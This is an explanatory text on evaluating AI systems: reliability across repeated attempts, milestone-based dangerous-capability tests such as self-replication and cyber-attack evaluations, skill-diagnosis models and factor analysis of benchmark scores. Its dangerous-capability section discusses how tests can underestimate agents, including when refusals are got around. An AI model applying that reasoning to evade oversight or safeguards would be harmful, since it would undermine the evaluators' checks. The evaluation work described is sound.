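*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed almost none of them all 20 times (0.665²⁰ is about 0.03%). So it had mastered nearly half the tasks and was unreliable on much of the rest. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of attempts and passed 89% of the tasks at least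 once, but it passed only 11% all 20 times.

The way success is measured can greatly change a comparison between models. In Wan and colleagues' tests, the 19 models' scores differed by at most seven points when one success in five attempts was enough, and by up to 44 points when all five had to succeed. The robot system succeeded at least once in ten trials on 88 of 100 tasks, and in all ten trials on 11.

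To estimate these figures for one task, a tester makes N attempts, counts C successes and looks at every possible group of *k* attempts. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the formula for at least one success, which is also the usual one:

1 − (number of ways to choose k of the N − C failures) / (number of ways to choose k of the N attempts).

With three successes in ten attempts and k = 5, there are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only failures, so the estimate is 92%. Putting 30% into the simpler formula gives 83%. That formula's estimates are too low on average because the true rate is uncertain and the formula is curved. The small number of attempts matters more than the choice of formula. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and so with a chance of at least one success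 in five from about 29% to more than 99%.

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses success in at least one of many attempts as a sign of whether a system can do a task at all. The result depends on the test's limits, including how many actions the agent may take in each attempt. It also applies only to the current system and neither predicts nor limits what the same model could do after more training.

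### Tests for dangerous capabilities

If testers miss a dangerous skill, a developer may release the system without the necessary safeguards. If they report a dangerous skill that the system lacks, the developer may withhold something useful or spend its effort on the wrong protections. Testers can test the components or the whole task, and the two approaches fail in different ways.

Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations, by Phuong and colleagues, used a *milestone method* for long tasks that an agent would rarely complete. The team divided each task into ordered milestones and started the agent at each one from a prepared state, as though it had already passed the earlier ones. They then used the product rule to calculate an upper limit on the chance of success in one complete run. On one four-milestone task, two models failed all ten runs at every milestone, and the reported limit was below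 one in 2,700. The team would have needed almost 10,000 consecutive failures to get a limit that low from complete runs. The milestone method needed only 40 short runs, but its limit is valid only if the product rule's assumptions hold.

*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many attempts an agent can make before those 40 failures no longer give 97.5% confidence that its chance of finishing is at most 1%. Each try at one milestone counts as an attempt. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the limit is 185 attempts, because the agent needs four successes in a row. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the limit is only 10, because it needs four successes in total.

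Both results assume that the agent's chance of passing a milestone never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened earlier. A shared cause breaks this assumption. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give an example with two milestones in which one hidden condition decides whether the agent passes both or neither. If the condition holds with probability *r*, the chance of finishing is *r*, but the product rule gives *r*². With four milestones and an *r* of 5%, the true chance is one in 20, but the rule gives one in 160,000. If the condition varied independently between test runs, such an agent would still fail all 40 short runs about 13% of the time.

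The milestones follow a single route, so they also miss an agent that completes the task by another route. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2024) showing that milestone estimates can understate success on the whole task. For a dangerous capability, underestimating is a worse error than overestimating.

RepliBench (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also relies on components. To detect early signs that AI systems could replicate themselves, it separately tests abilities that replication would require. The component results can show which abilities are present well before any system can do the whole job, but they don't give the probability that a system can do it, because a system may be unable to combine the abilities and may not need all of them. AISI has also tested seven language models on cyber-attacks that require long sequences of actions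 in two purpose-built practice networks, which directly measures whether a model can connect the steps.

Tests of the whole task can underestimate a system that a single obstacle is holding back. If an agent passes each of three stages 95% of the time but always fails a fourth because of a badly configured tool, it scores zero. If fixing the tool raises the fourth stage to 95% as well, the agent may complete the whole task about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). A step limit had a similar effect in *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web tasks, where Claude Opus 4.6 completed 44.5% of the tasks perfectly with a limit of 100 steps and 76.5% with a limit of 200.

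Such obstacles are common. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) reports that mistakes in using tools account for half or more of the failures in many agent tests. It also describes a cybersecurity test in which AISI's researchers found they had underestimated models because the models sometimes refused to continue. A refusal is a reason to think a model will be less dangerous in ordinary use, but it is weak evidence of what the model could do if someone got around the refusal.

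Since the two kinds of test fail in different ways, testers learn most from running both and looking at where they disagree.

| Components | Whole task | Possible explanation | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| all pass | fails | an obstacle, or parts that do not combine | read the logs, remove the obstacle and test again |
| some fail | passes | another route, or a faulty component test | find the route and add it to the component tests |
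| some fail | fails | a missing ability, or an obstacle in both tests | supply the missing result and see how far the system gets |

In the last row, a system that can finish the task once it has the missing result needs only one improvement to have the whole skill. Testers should report it separately from a system that fails every part.

How a benchmark should score repeated attempts depends on the threat. If a misuser can easily try many times and will know when an attempt has worked, the benchmark should report the chance of at least one success over as many attempts as that person could make. A 1% success rate per attempt gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent attempts. If a single failure would expose the misuser or end the attempt, the success rate per attempt is closer to the real risk.

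## Scoring items that need several skills at once

When a travel assistant fails to book the cheapest flight, the failure alone doesn't show whether it is bad at searching, comparing prices or filling in forms. But if the designer has listed the skills that each item requires, results on other items can narrow down the cause. Psychologists developed *cognitive diagnosis models* for pupils, which use such a list to estimate the skills a pupil has from their pattern of right and wrong answers.

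### Building a Q-matrix

A *Q-matrix*, which Kikumi Tatsuoka introduced in 1983, lists the skills each item requires. It has a row for each item and a column for each skill, with a 1 where the item needs the skill.

| Item | Search | Compare | Fill in forms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Find Friday's flights from Oslo to Rome | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Pick the cheapest of four flights in a list | 0 | 1 | 0 |
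| 3. Enter a passenger's details in a booking form | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 4. Find a particular flight and reserve a seat | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Find and book the cheapest flight | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Item 2 doesn't need search because the system receives the list. Experts traditionally fill in the table by hand, judging the items themselves or analysing how people describe their solutions. According to *Curriculum Brain* (2026), this work, not the statistics, stops people from using the models at scale.

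### What a wrong answer shows

The designer also has to say how the skills combine. The DINA model (for "deterministic inputs, noisy 'and' gate") is *conjunctive*, meaning that an item needs all of its skills. A system that has them all can still slip, and a system that lacks one or more can still guess correctly:

P(pass) = (1 − s)^η × g^(1 − η),

where s is the slip rate, g is the guess rate, and η is 1 if the system has every required skill and 0 otherwise.

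The DINO model replaces "and" with "or", so any one of the skills is enough. This would suit an item that asks for a flight's baggage allowance, if the system could either search the airline's website or send an enquiry form. Yoon, Gweon and Yoo (2024), in *Supervised diagnostic classification of cognitive attributes using data augmentation*, set out both models along with an additive one, in which each skill raises the chance of a pass by a fixed amount. The additive model is *compensatory*: one skill partly makes up for the lack of another. (Some researchers also call DINO compensatory, as *International Comparative Study of Statistics Learning Trajectories Based on PISA Data* does.)

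The table shows the chance of passing an item that lists two skills under each model, assuming a slip rate of 0.1 and a guess rate of 0.2. The additive column also assumes that each skill adds 35 percentage points.

| Skills the system has | DINA | Additive | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| One | 20% | 55% | 90% |
| Neither | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The choice of model therefore changes what a wrong answer means. Suppose a system has a 50% chance of having each of two skills, search and form filling, before the test, and then fails an item that lists both. The next table shows the chance that the system can fill in forms, given that failure.

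| What testers already know | DINA | Additive | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about its searching | 36% | 31% | 18% |
| It can search | 11% | 18% | 50% |
| It cannot search | 50% | 36% | 11% |

If the system can search, a failure under DINA is strong evidence that it can't fill in forms. Under DINO the same failure is no evidence about forms, because searching was enough to pass and the system must have slipped. If the system can't search, a failure is strong evidence that it can't fill in forms under DINO, but no evidence about forms under DINA. A designer who picks the wrong model will lead the developer to work on a skill that may not need fixing.

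To combine several answers, the designer multiplies their probabilities under each possible set of skills, then divides each product by the sum of the products. Suppose a system passes items 1 and 3, which test search and form filling separately, but fails item 4, which needs both. With the same slip and guess rates, DINA gives a 20% chance that the system has both skills, 36% that it has only search, 36% that it has only form filling, and 8% that it has neither. A lucky guess on one of the easy items is therefore a more likely explanation than a slip on item 4. If the system had passed five items of each easy kind, the chance that it had both skills would be 99%, and the failure on item 4 would almost certainly be a slip.

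### Choosing items that separate the skills

A Q-matrix can be accurate and still useless for estimating skills. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, proved exactly what DINA requires if the slip rates, the guess rates and the share of test-takers with each set of skills are all unknown:

- Every skill has an item that needs that skill and no other.
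- At least three items need each skill.
- After setting aside one single-skill item per skill, no two skills have identical columns in the rest of the table.

The five travel items break two of these rules. Only items 2 and 5 test comparing, and without items 1 to 3, the columns for search and forms are identical. Adding one item for search alone and one for comparing alone would fix both.

More data cannot fix a test design that lets different guess rates fit the results equally well. Gu and Xu simulated 100,000 test-takers on a test with one item for each of two skills and eight items that needed both. The true guess rate was 20% on every item. A set of estimates with guess rates of 32% and 5% for the two single-skill items fitted the data as well as a set with the correct rates. A designer who had measured the guess rates separately, for example by disconnecting the search tool, could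 have ruled out the wrong set.

The proof also covers DINO, and more general models need at least the same conditions. But the proof assumes that every combination of skills occurs among the test-takers, so a designer has to check the design separately if the skills being tested form a partial order.

The rules also make it awkward to model systems that have two skills but can't use them together. The designer could add a column for "combining", but no item can test combining alone. The practical solution is to estimate the combining skill only for systems that have clearly shown both other skills on many separate items.

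### Q-matrices written by AI

Thousands of benchmark items are too many to label by hand, so three research teams in 2026 used AI models to write the Q-matrix.

*SKILLEVAL* (Arda, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest of these studies. It took questions from five benchmarks covering mathematics, science, reasoning and following instructions, and used GPT-4o-mini to identify the skills each question needed. The model gave 13,276 different phrases, which a program grouped by meaning into 100 skills.

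In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) grouped hard mathematics problems by the similarity of their text and solutions. They first assigned each problem one skill, then used the models' results to revise the list of skills each problem needs. For example, a problem asking for the smallest distance between a point and a curve was initially listed under the range of functions. The models' results led them to add solving equations, which the solution does involve.

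In April 2026, Zhang, Gong and colleagues used more human supervision in *Beyond Scores*. Experts reviewed the whole list of abilities and checked a random 10% of the AI model's labels.

| | Arda and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 3,811 | 2,765 | 41 |
| Items | 9,523 | 903 | three mathematics benchmarks |
| Skills | 100 | 28 | 35 |
| How skills combine | learned from the results | DINA | learned from the results |

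Arda and colleagues had three engineers check 780 pairs of a skill and a question. For 83.6% of the pairs, a majority agreed that the question needed the skill. If errors were independent, both labels would be right for about 70% of questions labeled with two skills. The engineers judged only the listed skills, so the check could not find missing ones. A missing skill can also distort the scores for listed skills. If item 4 listed only search, a system that could search but not fill in forms would usually fail it, and the failure would lower its search score.

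In Liu and colleagues' results, the average guess rate was 0.15, but the average slip rate was about 0.5, so a model that supposedly had every skill a problem needed still failed it about half the time. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the problems, but the skills may be too broad or the list may leave some out. DINA also assumes that a model either has a skill or lacks it, which fits badly if most models have the skill to some degree and problems vary in difficulty.

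Their simulations offer limited reassurance because none used slip rates above 0.3. With 30 skills, 1,000 items, and slip and guess rates of 0.3, the method got about 98% of individual skill judgments right, but the whole profile right for only 51% to 61% of the simulated systems. The average of a model's 28 skill estimates ranked the models almost exactly as plain accuracy did, with a correlation of 0.96, so any new information has to come from the differences between a model's skills.

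All three methods have trouble with skills that are tested by only a few items. More than a third of the 100 skills in SkillEval had fewer than ten items. Zhang and colleagues found that their ability estimates were unreliable with so few items, so a designer should merge such skills or write more items for them.

### What SkillEval gained and gave up

Arda and colleagues compared SkillEval with IRTNet, a model that also describes each system by a list of numbers but lets every item draw on all of them. IRTNet's numbers have no names, and retraining the model can arrange them differently while its predictions stay equally good, much as a map can be rotated without changing the distances between towns.

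The researchers retrained both methods and compared each method's estimates across runs. For a given skill, SkillEval's estimates from two runs correlated at 0.96 on average. IRTNet's correlation was about zero, rising only to between 0.10 and 0.43 after the researchers rotated one set of results to match the other as closely as possible. A designer therefore couldn't publish one of IRTNet's numbers as an "algebra" score and expect it to mean the same thing after the next update.

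SkillEval was more stable but worse at predicting results on unseen items, because it can use only the skills on an item's list. Its accuracy was 67.6%, compared with 69.4% for IRTNet, and its AUC was 72.2%, compared with 75.4%. AUC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random predictions score 50%. But SkillEval was better at predicting each model's score on each benchmark. On the mathematics benchmark, its predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.98, compared with 0.85 for IRTNet.

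A stable profile can still be wrong, because SkillEval uses the same Q-matrix (the table of which skills each item needs) in every run, and a wrong label in it will produce the same error every time. Arda and colleagues also checked how well a model's estimate for a skill predicted its accuracy on new items for that skill, after accounting for other information. The estimates added little to what simpler scores already provided.

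| Information already taken into account | Remaining correlation |
|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.35 |
| Accuracy on each of the five benchmarks | 0.14 |
| Accuracy on each of 38 subtasks | 0.02 |

So the 100 skills added almost no information about accuracy beyond the 38 subtask scores, though the named skills may still be easier to interpret.

Good predictions on unseen items can also come mostly from knowing which items are hard. When Arda and colleagues gave 200 new models the same average profile, without using any of their answers, the AUC was 68%. Using more than 7,000 answers from each model raised it to 69%. Zhang and colleagues report AUCs of 80% to 89% for new items from the same benchmark and 77% to 86% for items from another one. They compare these with predictions from a model's overall accuracy, which must have an AUC of 50% because they give every item the same chance of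 success. The average profile of all 41 models would be a more demanding baseline.

SkillEval also failed on items too different from those it was trained on. When Arda and colleagues trained it on three benchmarks and tested it on the other two, its AUC was 47%, no better than chance. This was partly because 15 of the 100 skills had no items in the training set.

SkillEval requires only that having more of a skill never lowers the chance of passing an item. It doesn't assume that items are conjunctive or compensatory. Arda and colleagues give two examples of how the pass rate depends on which of two skills a model has.

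| | Both | Only the first | Only the second | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following trades of books (first skill: order of events; second: who has what) | 74% | 33% | 22% | 10% |
| Writing to instructions (first skill: word count; second: dialogue in Urdu) | 93% | 97% | 42% | 12% |

The book problem looks roughly conjunctive, although DINA would give the last three groups the same pass rate. Arda and colleagues call the writing task compensatory because either skill helps. But the word-count skill helps much more, whereas DINO would give both single-skill groups the same high pass rate. This is perhaps because the scoring tests the answer's length more strictly than its Urdu. A designer who sees this pattern should check the scoring rule before drawing conclusions about the skills.

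The same data appear to contain many order reversals. The strongest model failed about 732 of the 1,905 test items, and at least one small model succeeded on 723 of those. With thousands of models in the pool, lucky guesses could produce most of these reversals, so they aren't evidence that small models have special skills.

### ADeLe's scales of demand

A Q-matrix records whether an item needs a skill, but not how much of it. Adding two numbers and solving an olympiad problem could both have a 1 under "mathematics". *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) introduced ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which instead rates each item from 0 to 5 on 18 scales. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

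Eleven of the scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, and five cover areas of knowledge. The other two are *atypicality*, how unlikely it is that the question has appeared elsewhere, and *volume*, which depends on how long a competent person would need to answer it. A separate rating records how hard the answer is to guess. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, someone moves Sally's marble while she is away, and the question is where she will look for it. This question might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.

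Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate the demands of 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To measure an ability, they keep only the questions on which no other demand is rated higher than the demand for that ability. They then plot the system's success rate at each level and fit an S-shaped curve. The system's score is the level at which it passes half the time. Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, but it may still fail some questions at level 4 or below.

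One advantage is that the score doesn't depend on which other systems the designer tests, unlike an estimate from a cognitive diagnosis model. It should also depend less on the mix of easy and hard questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repeating the level-5 science questions 500 times would lower Llama's accuracy from 62% to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3.

The score still depends on the other demands, because the rule allows them to be as high as the mathematics demand. Suppose a system passes 90% of the level-4 mathematics questions that demand little else, but only 30% of those that also rate 4 on several other scales. If a third of the questions are of the first kind, the system passes half of them all and gets a mathematics ability of about 4. A benchmark with a larger share of questions of the first kind would give the same system a higher score.

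Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to check whether benchmarks test what they are meant to test. They say a benchmark lacks *specificity* if it makes substantial demands on abilities other than the intended one, and lacks *sensitivity* if its questions cover too narrow a range of levels of the intended ability.

- The Civil Service Examination benchmark is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also make considerable demands on most of the other scales.
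- LiveBench's reasoning questions, intended for logical and spatial reasoning, have the same fault.
- TimeQA, TempReason and TimeDial, which test reasoning about time, cover only a narrow range of difficulty.

A low score on the Civil Service questions could therefore come from missing knowledge rather than bad logic. The ratings also help explain why researchers disagree about whether AI models can reason. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports that the conflicting claims come from tests that demand very different levels of the same abilities. A system with a logic ability of 4 would pass most questions at level 2 and fail most at level 5, so tests at those two levels could lead to opposite conclusions about whether it can reason.

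### Systems that solve items another way

The Q-matrices and ADeLe's ratings mostly describe what a question demands of someone who solves it the way a person would. An AI system may instead remember the answer, use a calculator or find a shortcut. A question rated 4 for working with quantities might then require the system to do little more than copy a number.

Raters can agree on ratings that don't fit AI systems. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.86 on average with the consensus of five people, which shows that GPT-4o and the people applied the scales similarly. Zhou and colleagues write that humans are not the gold standard here. As further support for the ratings, they point to how simple programs, one trained for each of 15 models, predicted success from the ratings.

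| Questions to predict | AUC from the ratings |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 84% |
| New tasks | 81% |
| New benchmarks | 75% |

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict from the text of the questions. It did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones. This is good evidence that the ratings capture something that makes questions hard for AI systems as well as for people, but weaker evidence that they identify the right ability. Demands often rise together, so a program could predict failure from a high rating for logic even if the system failed because the question was long.

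On new benchmarks, AUC fell by 5 to 11 points for models that reason at length before answering, but by only 1 to 6 points for the others. Perhaps the ratings describe less well how reasoning models solve questions. Zhou and colleagues instead suggest that the 20 benchmarks leave gaps in the range of demands and contain too few questions hard enough for the strongest models. The results are compatible with both explanations. The atypicality scale helps detect memorized answers, but raters can only estimate whether a developer trained on a question.

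Revising a Q-matrix from the results, as Liu and colleagues do, can correct some human assumptions about which skills each item needs. But the same table still applies to every system, and no single row for "book a flight" fits both systems that use forms and systems that use a company booking service. As with prerequisites, the designer needs a rule that allows for either route.

The most direct check is to supply a skill's result or remove its tool, as in the tests of prerequisites and combined skills. If supplying correct search results raises the pass rate on questions rated high on search, searching was holding the system back. If disconnecting the search tool makes no difference, the system isn't using search on these questions, and the designer shouldn't count the results as evidence about how well it searches.

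## Checking how many separate abilities the data support

A Q-matrix can list searching, comparing prices and filling in forms as three skills even if they are not separate abilities. If every system that is good at one is equally good at the others, reporting three scores gives readers little more information than reporting one. A designer can check whether this is the case with results from many systems, although the answer depends partly on which systems are in the sample.

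### Scores that should agree and scores that should differ

The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske set out the basic check in 1959. Scores meant to measure the same ability should correlate strongly (*convergent validity*) and should correlate less strongly with scores meant to measure other abilities (*discriminant validity*). Campbell and Fiske also wanted researchers to measure each ability in several ways, since two tests can correlate simply because they have the same format.

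Suppose a designer tests searching and form filling, each with multiple-choice questions and on live websites, and finds these correlations.

| Pair of tests | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Same skill, different formats | 0.5 |
| Different skills, same format | 0.8 |
| Different skills, different formats | 0.4 |

The correlation rises from 0.4 to 0.5 when two tests share a skill, but to 0.8 when they share a format. A designer who used only multiple-choice questions would see the 0.8 correlation and might conclude that searching and form filling are almost the same ability.

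Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran this kind of check on 56 benchmarks with 53 models. Benchmarks labeled "reasoning" or "knowledge" often correlated as strongly with benchmarks for other capabilities as with those that had the same label. Safety benchmarks with the same label often correlated only weakly with each other. Some of them may be invalid, or their designers may have meant different things by "bias" or "refusal". In some cases, the correlations depended more on whether benchmarks shared a format than on whether they shared a label.

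The check can also show that a single benchmark is mislabeled. BBQ asks questions about people in short scenarios to detect social bias. But models' accuracy on it correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, possibly because a model has to understand the scenario to answer correctly. Desai and colleagues point out that BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result developers report for a new model.

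They also used a test that works on individual items, which a designer can apply to any two subscores:

1. Take the same number of items from each test and hide 20% of the models' results.
2. Fit the Rasch model to the rest, with one ability per model.
3. Fit it again, with a separate ability for each test.
4. Compare how well the two versions predict the hidden results.

If a statistical model with two abilities predicts the results no better than a model with one, the results don't justify reporting two scores. If it does predict better, the tests differ in some way, but the designer still has to rule out format as the cause.

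Nearly all capability scores correlate among language models, so a designer who took *discriminant validity* to require zero correlation would reject almost every pair of abilities. Requiring a lower correlation is more realistic. The stricter requirement is sometimes used, as when *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) recommends using theory to decide in advance which abilities should correlate, such as reasoning and working memory, and which should not, such as reasoning and social intelligence.

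### The factor model

With more than a few tests, comparing pairs becomes unwieldy. *Factor analysis* looks for a small number of hidden abilities that would produce all the correlations at once. Its basic equation is

x = Lf + e,

where x is the list of a system's test scores and f the list of its abilities. L contains the *loadings*, which are how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is whatever is peculiar to each test, including noise.

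If a single ability explains how test scores are correlated, and the scores are on a standard scale, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. For example, if searching, comparing and form filling have loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, searching should correlate at 0.72 with comparing and 0.63 with form filling, and comparing should correlate at 0.56 with form filling. If comparing and form filling correlate at 0.80 instead, they must share something that searching doesn't, which could be a second ability or the same website.

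The *general factor* is a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation among all the tests. To decide whether the data support more factors, researchers often use *parallel analysis*, which keeps only the factors that explain more variation than factors found in random numbers. Other rules keep more factors. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites one earlier analysis that found three factors in language models' scores and another that found eight, and attributes such differences partly to the choice of rule.

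### The case for one dimension

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed the scores of 156 language models on ten widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis kept one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variance. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, so each shared at least 58% of its variance with it (0.76² ≈ 0.58).

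Zhu found much the same with 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid professional work. Among 96 model configurations with scores on all 12, the largest component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. Epoch AI reports that benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding, correlate nearly as strongly (median rank correlation 0.68) as benchmarks in the same category (0.79).

These figures show that one number can summarise the benchmark results fairly well. They do not establish that the models have one underlying capacity, because a general factor can appear either when one capacity drives every score or when the tests draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, notes that psychologists have long argued about this distinction in people.

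### How Epoch AI fits its index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses one dimension to compare models that took different tests. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The formula, given in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope. This is the Rasch formula with a slope added, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single items.

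Scores from models that took two benchmarks put the benchmarks' difficulties on the same scale. Suppose both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, and model P scores 73% on benchmark X and 27% on benchmark Y. P's capability is then 10 points above X's difficulty and 10 points below Y's, so Y is 20 points harder than X. Model Q took only Y and scored 50%, so its capability equals Y's difficulty and is 20 points above X's. The formula therefore predicts that Q would score 88% on X.

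The real fit estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together and gives each model a range of plausible values. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The slope determines how wide a range of models a benchmark can tell apart. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more capability points on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles with a slope of 0.21, and about 35 more on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08.

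*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, reports that the fitted scores accounted for an average of 71% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The researchers had fitted the model to these same results, so the figure shows how well one dimension describes known scores, not how well it predicts new ones.

Some of the remaining variation follows a pattern. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a second, borderline dimension that separates agent tasks from vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude. Epoch also estimates separate indices for software and mathematics, using only the results from each field and keeping the benchmark difficulties fixed. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models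 usually score above their general index on software and below it on mathematics, though the mathematics gap was under one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

These indices are useful for comparing models but not the speed of progress in the two fields, because the method scales both indices to rise at the same pace as the general index, as Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains.

### Correlations that come from progress

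Newer and bigger models tend to be better at everything, which can make unrelated skills look like one ability. Here are invented scores for eight models, with each model's search score first and its form-filling score second.

| Generation | Scores (searching, form filling) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Older | (20, 20), (20, 40), (40, 20), (40, 40) | 0 |
| Newer | (60, 60), (60, 80), (80, 60), (80, 80) | 0 |
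| Both together | all eight | 0.8 |

A single component would account for 90% of the variance in all eight models' scores. But once we know a model's generation, its searching score doesn't help predict its form-filling score.

General factors in real data shrink when researchers adjust for progress, but they don't disappear. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used 4,395 models' scores on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-bench. Removing the part of each score predicted by parameter count lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu removed the effect of release date, which lowered the largest factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to about 60%. In Krakauer's smaller set of 19 models and five benchmarks, the same adjustment lowered the largest component's share from 90% to 77%.

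The adjusted correlations could be too low or too high. Later models are better partly because of real advances, and an advance in one general ability would raise many scores together, so adjusting for release date also removes the correlation that such an advance produces. But release date and parameter count are crude measures of how well a developer trained a model, so some of the remaining correlation may still come from better training in general.

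Krakauer also argues that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models released from September 2024 onward. The second figure comes from four models, far too few to establish a trend.

Krakauer also infers specialisation from the correlations between the five benchmarks, most of which turned negative after the largest component was removed, with an average of −0.24. That average is mostly a mathematical consequence of removing the component, which weights the five benchmarks almost equally. What is left of each model's scores must therefore add up to about zero, and five equally variable numbers that always add up to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, whatever they measure.

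### A model that separates size from ability

Kearns also tried to build size into the factor model. In the *structured capabilities model*, a model's size influences its abilities and the abilities determine its scores:

ability = w × log(number of parameters) + whatever size does not explain.

Kearns also transformed the scores to follow an S-shaped curve with a floor for guessing. In an ordinary factor model of the untransformed scores, one dominant factor accounted for 72% of the common variance. The structured model split it into three main factors, which accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concluded that the dominant factor was a stand-in for size.

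But a third version, which used the S-shaped curve and left out size, had shares of 41%, 37% and 14%, so the curve alone was enough to split the dominant factor. Size had also explained only 47% of that factor's variation.

The measures of fit disagree about whether size belongs in the model.

| Measure of fit (S-shaped versions) | Without size | With size |
|---|---|---|
| CFI (higher is better) | 0.984 | 0.978 |
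| RMSEA (lower is better) | 0.062 | 0.068 |
| SRMR (lower is better) | 0.011 | 0.014 |
| AIC (lower is better) | 222,038 | 218,743 |

The first three measure how closely the model reproduces the correlations, and all three got slightly worse. AIC weighs how likely the model makes the data against how complex the model is. It improved, but some improvement was expected because the second version had an extra piece of information that helps predict scores.

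Kearns then hid one task at a time and predicted the best models' scores on it, using abilities estimated from the other 18 tasks. The rival method, *observational scaling laws*, uses principal components, which do not account for noise in individual tests. The structured model had a lower error on 12 of the 19 tasks and a lower average error, 1.16 against 1.47. Neither result is strong. If each method were equally likely to win on each task, the structured model would win on at least 12 about 18% of the time. About 70% of the difference in error came from one task, and Kearns reports that the difference in average error was not statistically significant. Predictions from model size alone were much worse, with an average error of 3.56, so performance on other tasks clearly contains information that size does not.

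The structured model is a sensible way to test whether a factor only reflects the AI models' size. The evidence so far doesn't show that it identifies real abilities better than the alternatives do, and the hidden tasks were all multiple-choice questions from the same collection.

### Why people do not fit on the same axis

Adding people to the data causes a more basic problem for a single axis. Most people do very well on ARC-AGI's puzzles and badly on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, while many models do the reverse. For example, a person might score 95% on the puzzles and 30% on the science questions, while a model scores 30% and 85%.

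Under Epoch's formula, a score above 50% means that capability exceeds difficulty. The person's results therefore imply that the science benchmark is harder than the puzzles, and the model's results imply the opposite. No choice of capabilities, difficulties or slopes can fit both. This is another example of an order of difficulty that models share with each other but not with people.

In 2026, researchers extended the index to four axes and included nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. Each benchmark has a weight for each axis, and strength on one axis can make up for weakness on another. The researchers named the axes after the benchmarks that depended on them most: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agent tasks, and older question-and-answer tests. The best models scored higher than every human group on the science axis but still lower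 than human experts on the abstract puzzle axis.

Four axes predicted left-out scores much better than one. But the researchers had results for only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark, or about six per test-taker. Without further assumptions, repeated runs produced different axes. The researchers therefore assumed that experts are at least as good as generalists at every skill and that new releases usually improve on old ones, but four of ten runs still placed some human groups and older models differently. The fourth axis may also reflect release dates more than abilities, because nobody had run its main benchmarks on the newest models.

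The extension is good evidence that one axis is too few to describe people and models together, but weak evidence that there are exactly four axes or that these four are the right ones.

### What would show that two skills are distinct

Correlations alone can't show why skills go together. Epoch's article on "Claudiness" contrasts two possible explanations. One deep ability may improve everything, or developers may be improving many unrelated abilities at once because customers want them all. Both would produce much the same benchmark scores.

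**Training one skill** is the most direct test of whether two skills can change separately. Suppose a developer trains a travel assistant only on forms, and its form-filling score rises from 40% to 70% while its searching score stays at 50%. Form-filling can then improve without searching. If searching also rises, the training may have improved an ability that both skills need, or taught the assistant to use the website that appears in both tests. Testing on an unfamiliar website would help distinguish these explanations. The developer should also train the assistant on searching alone, since one skill may depend on the other.

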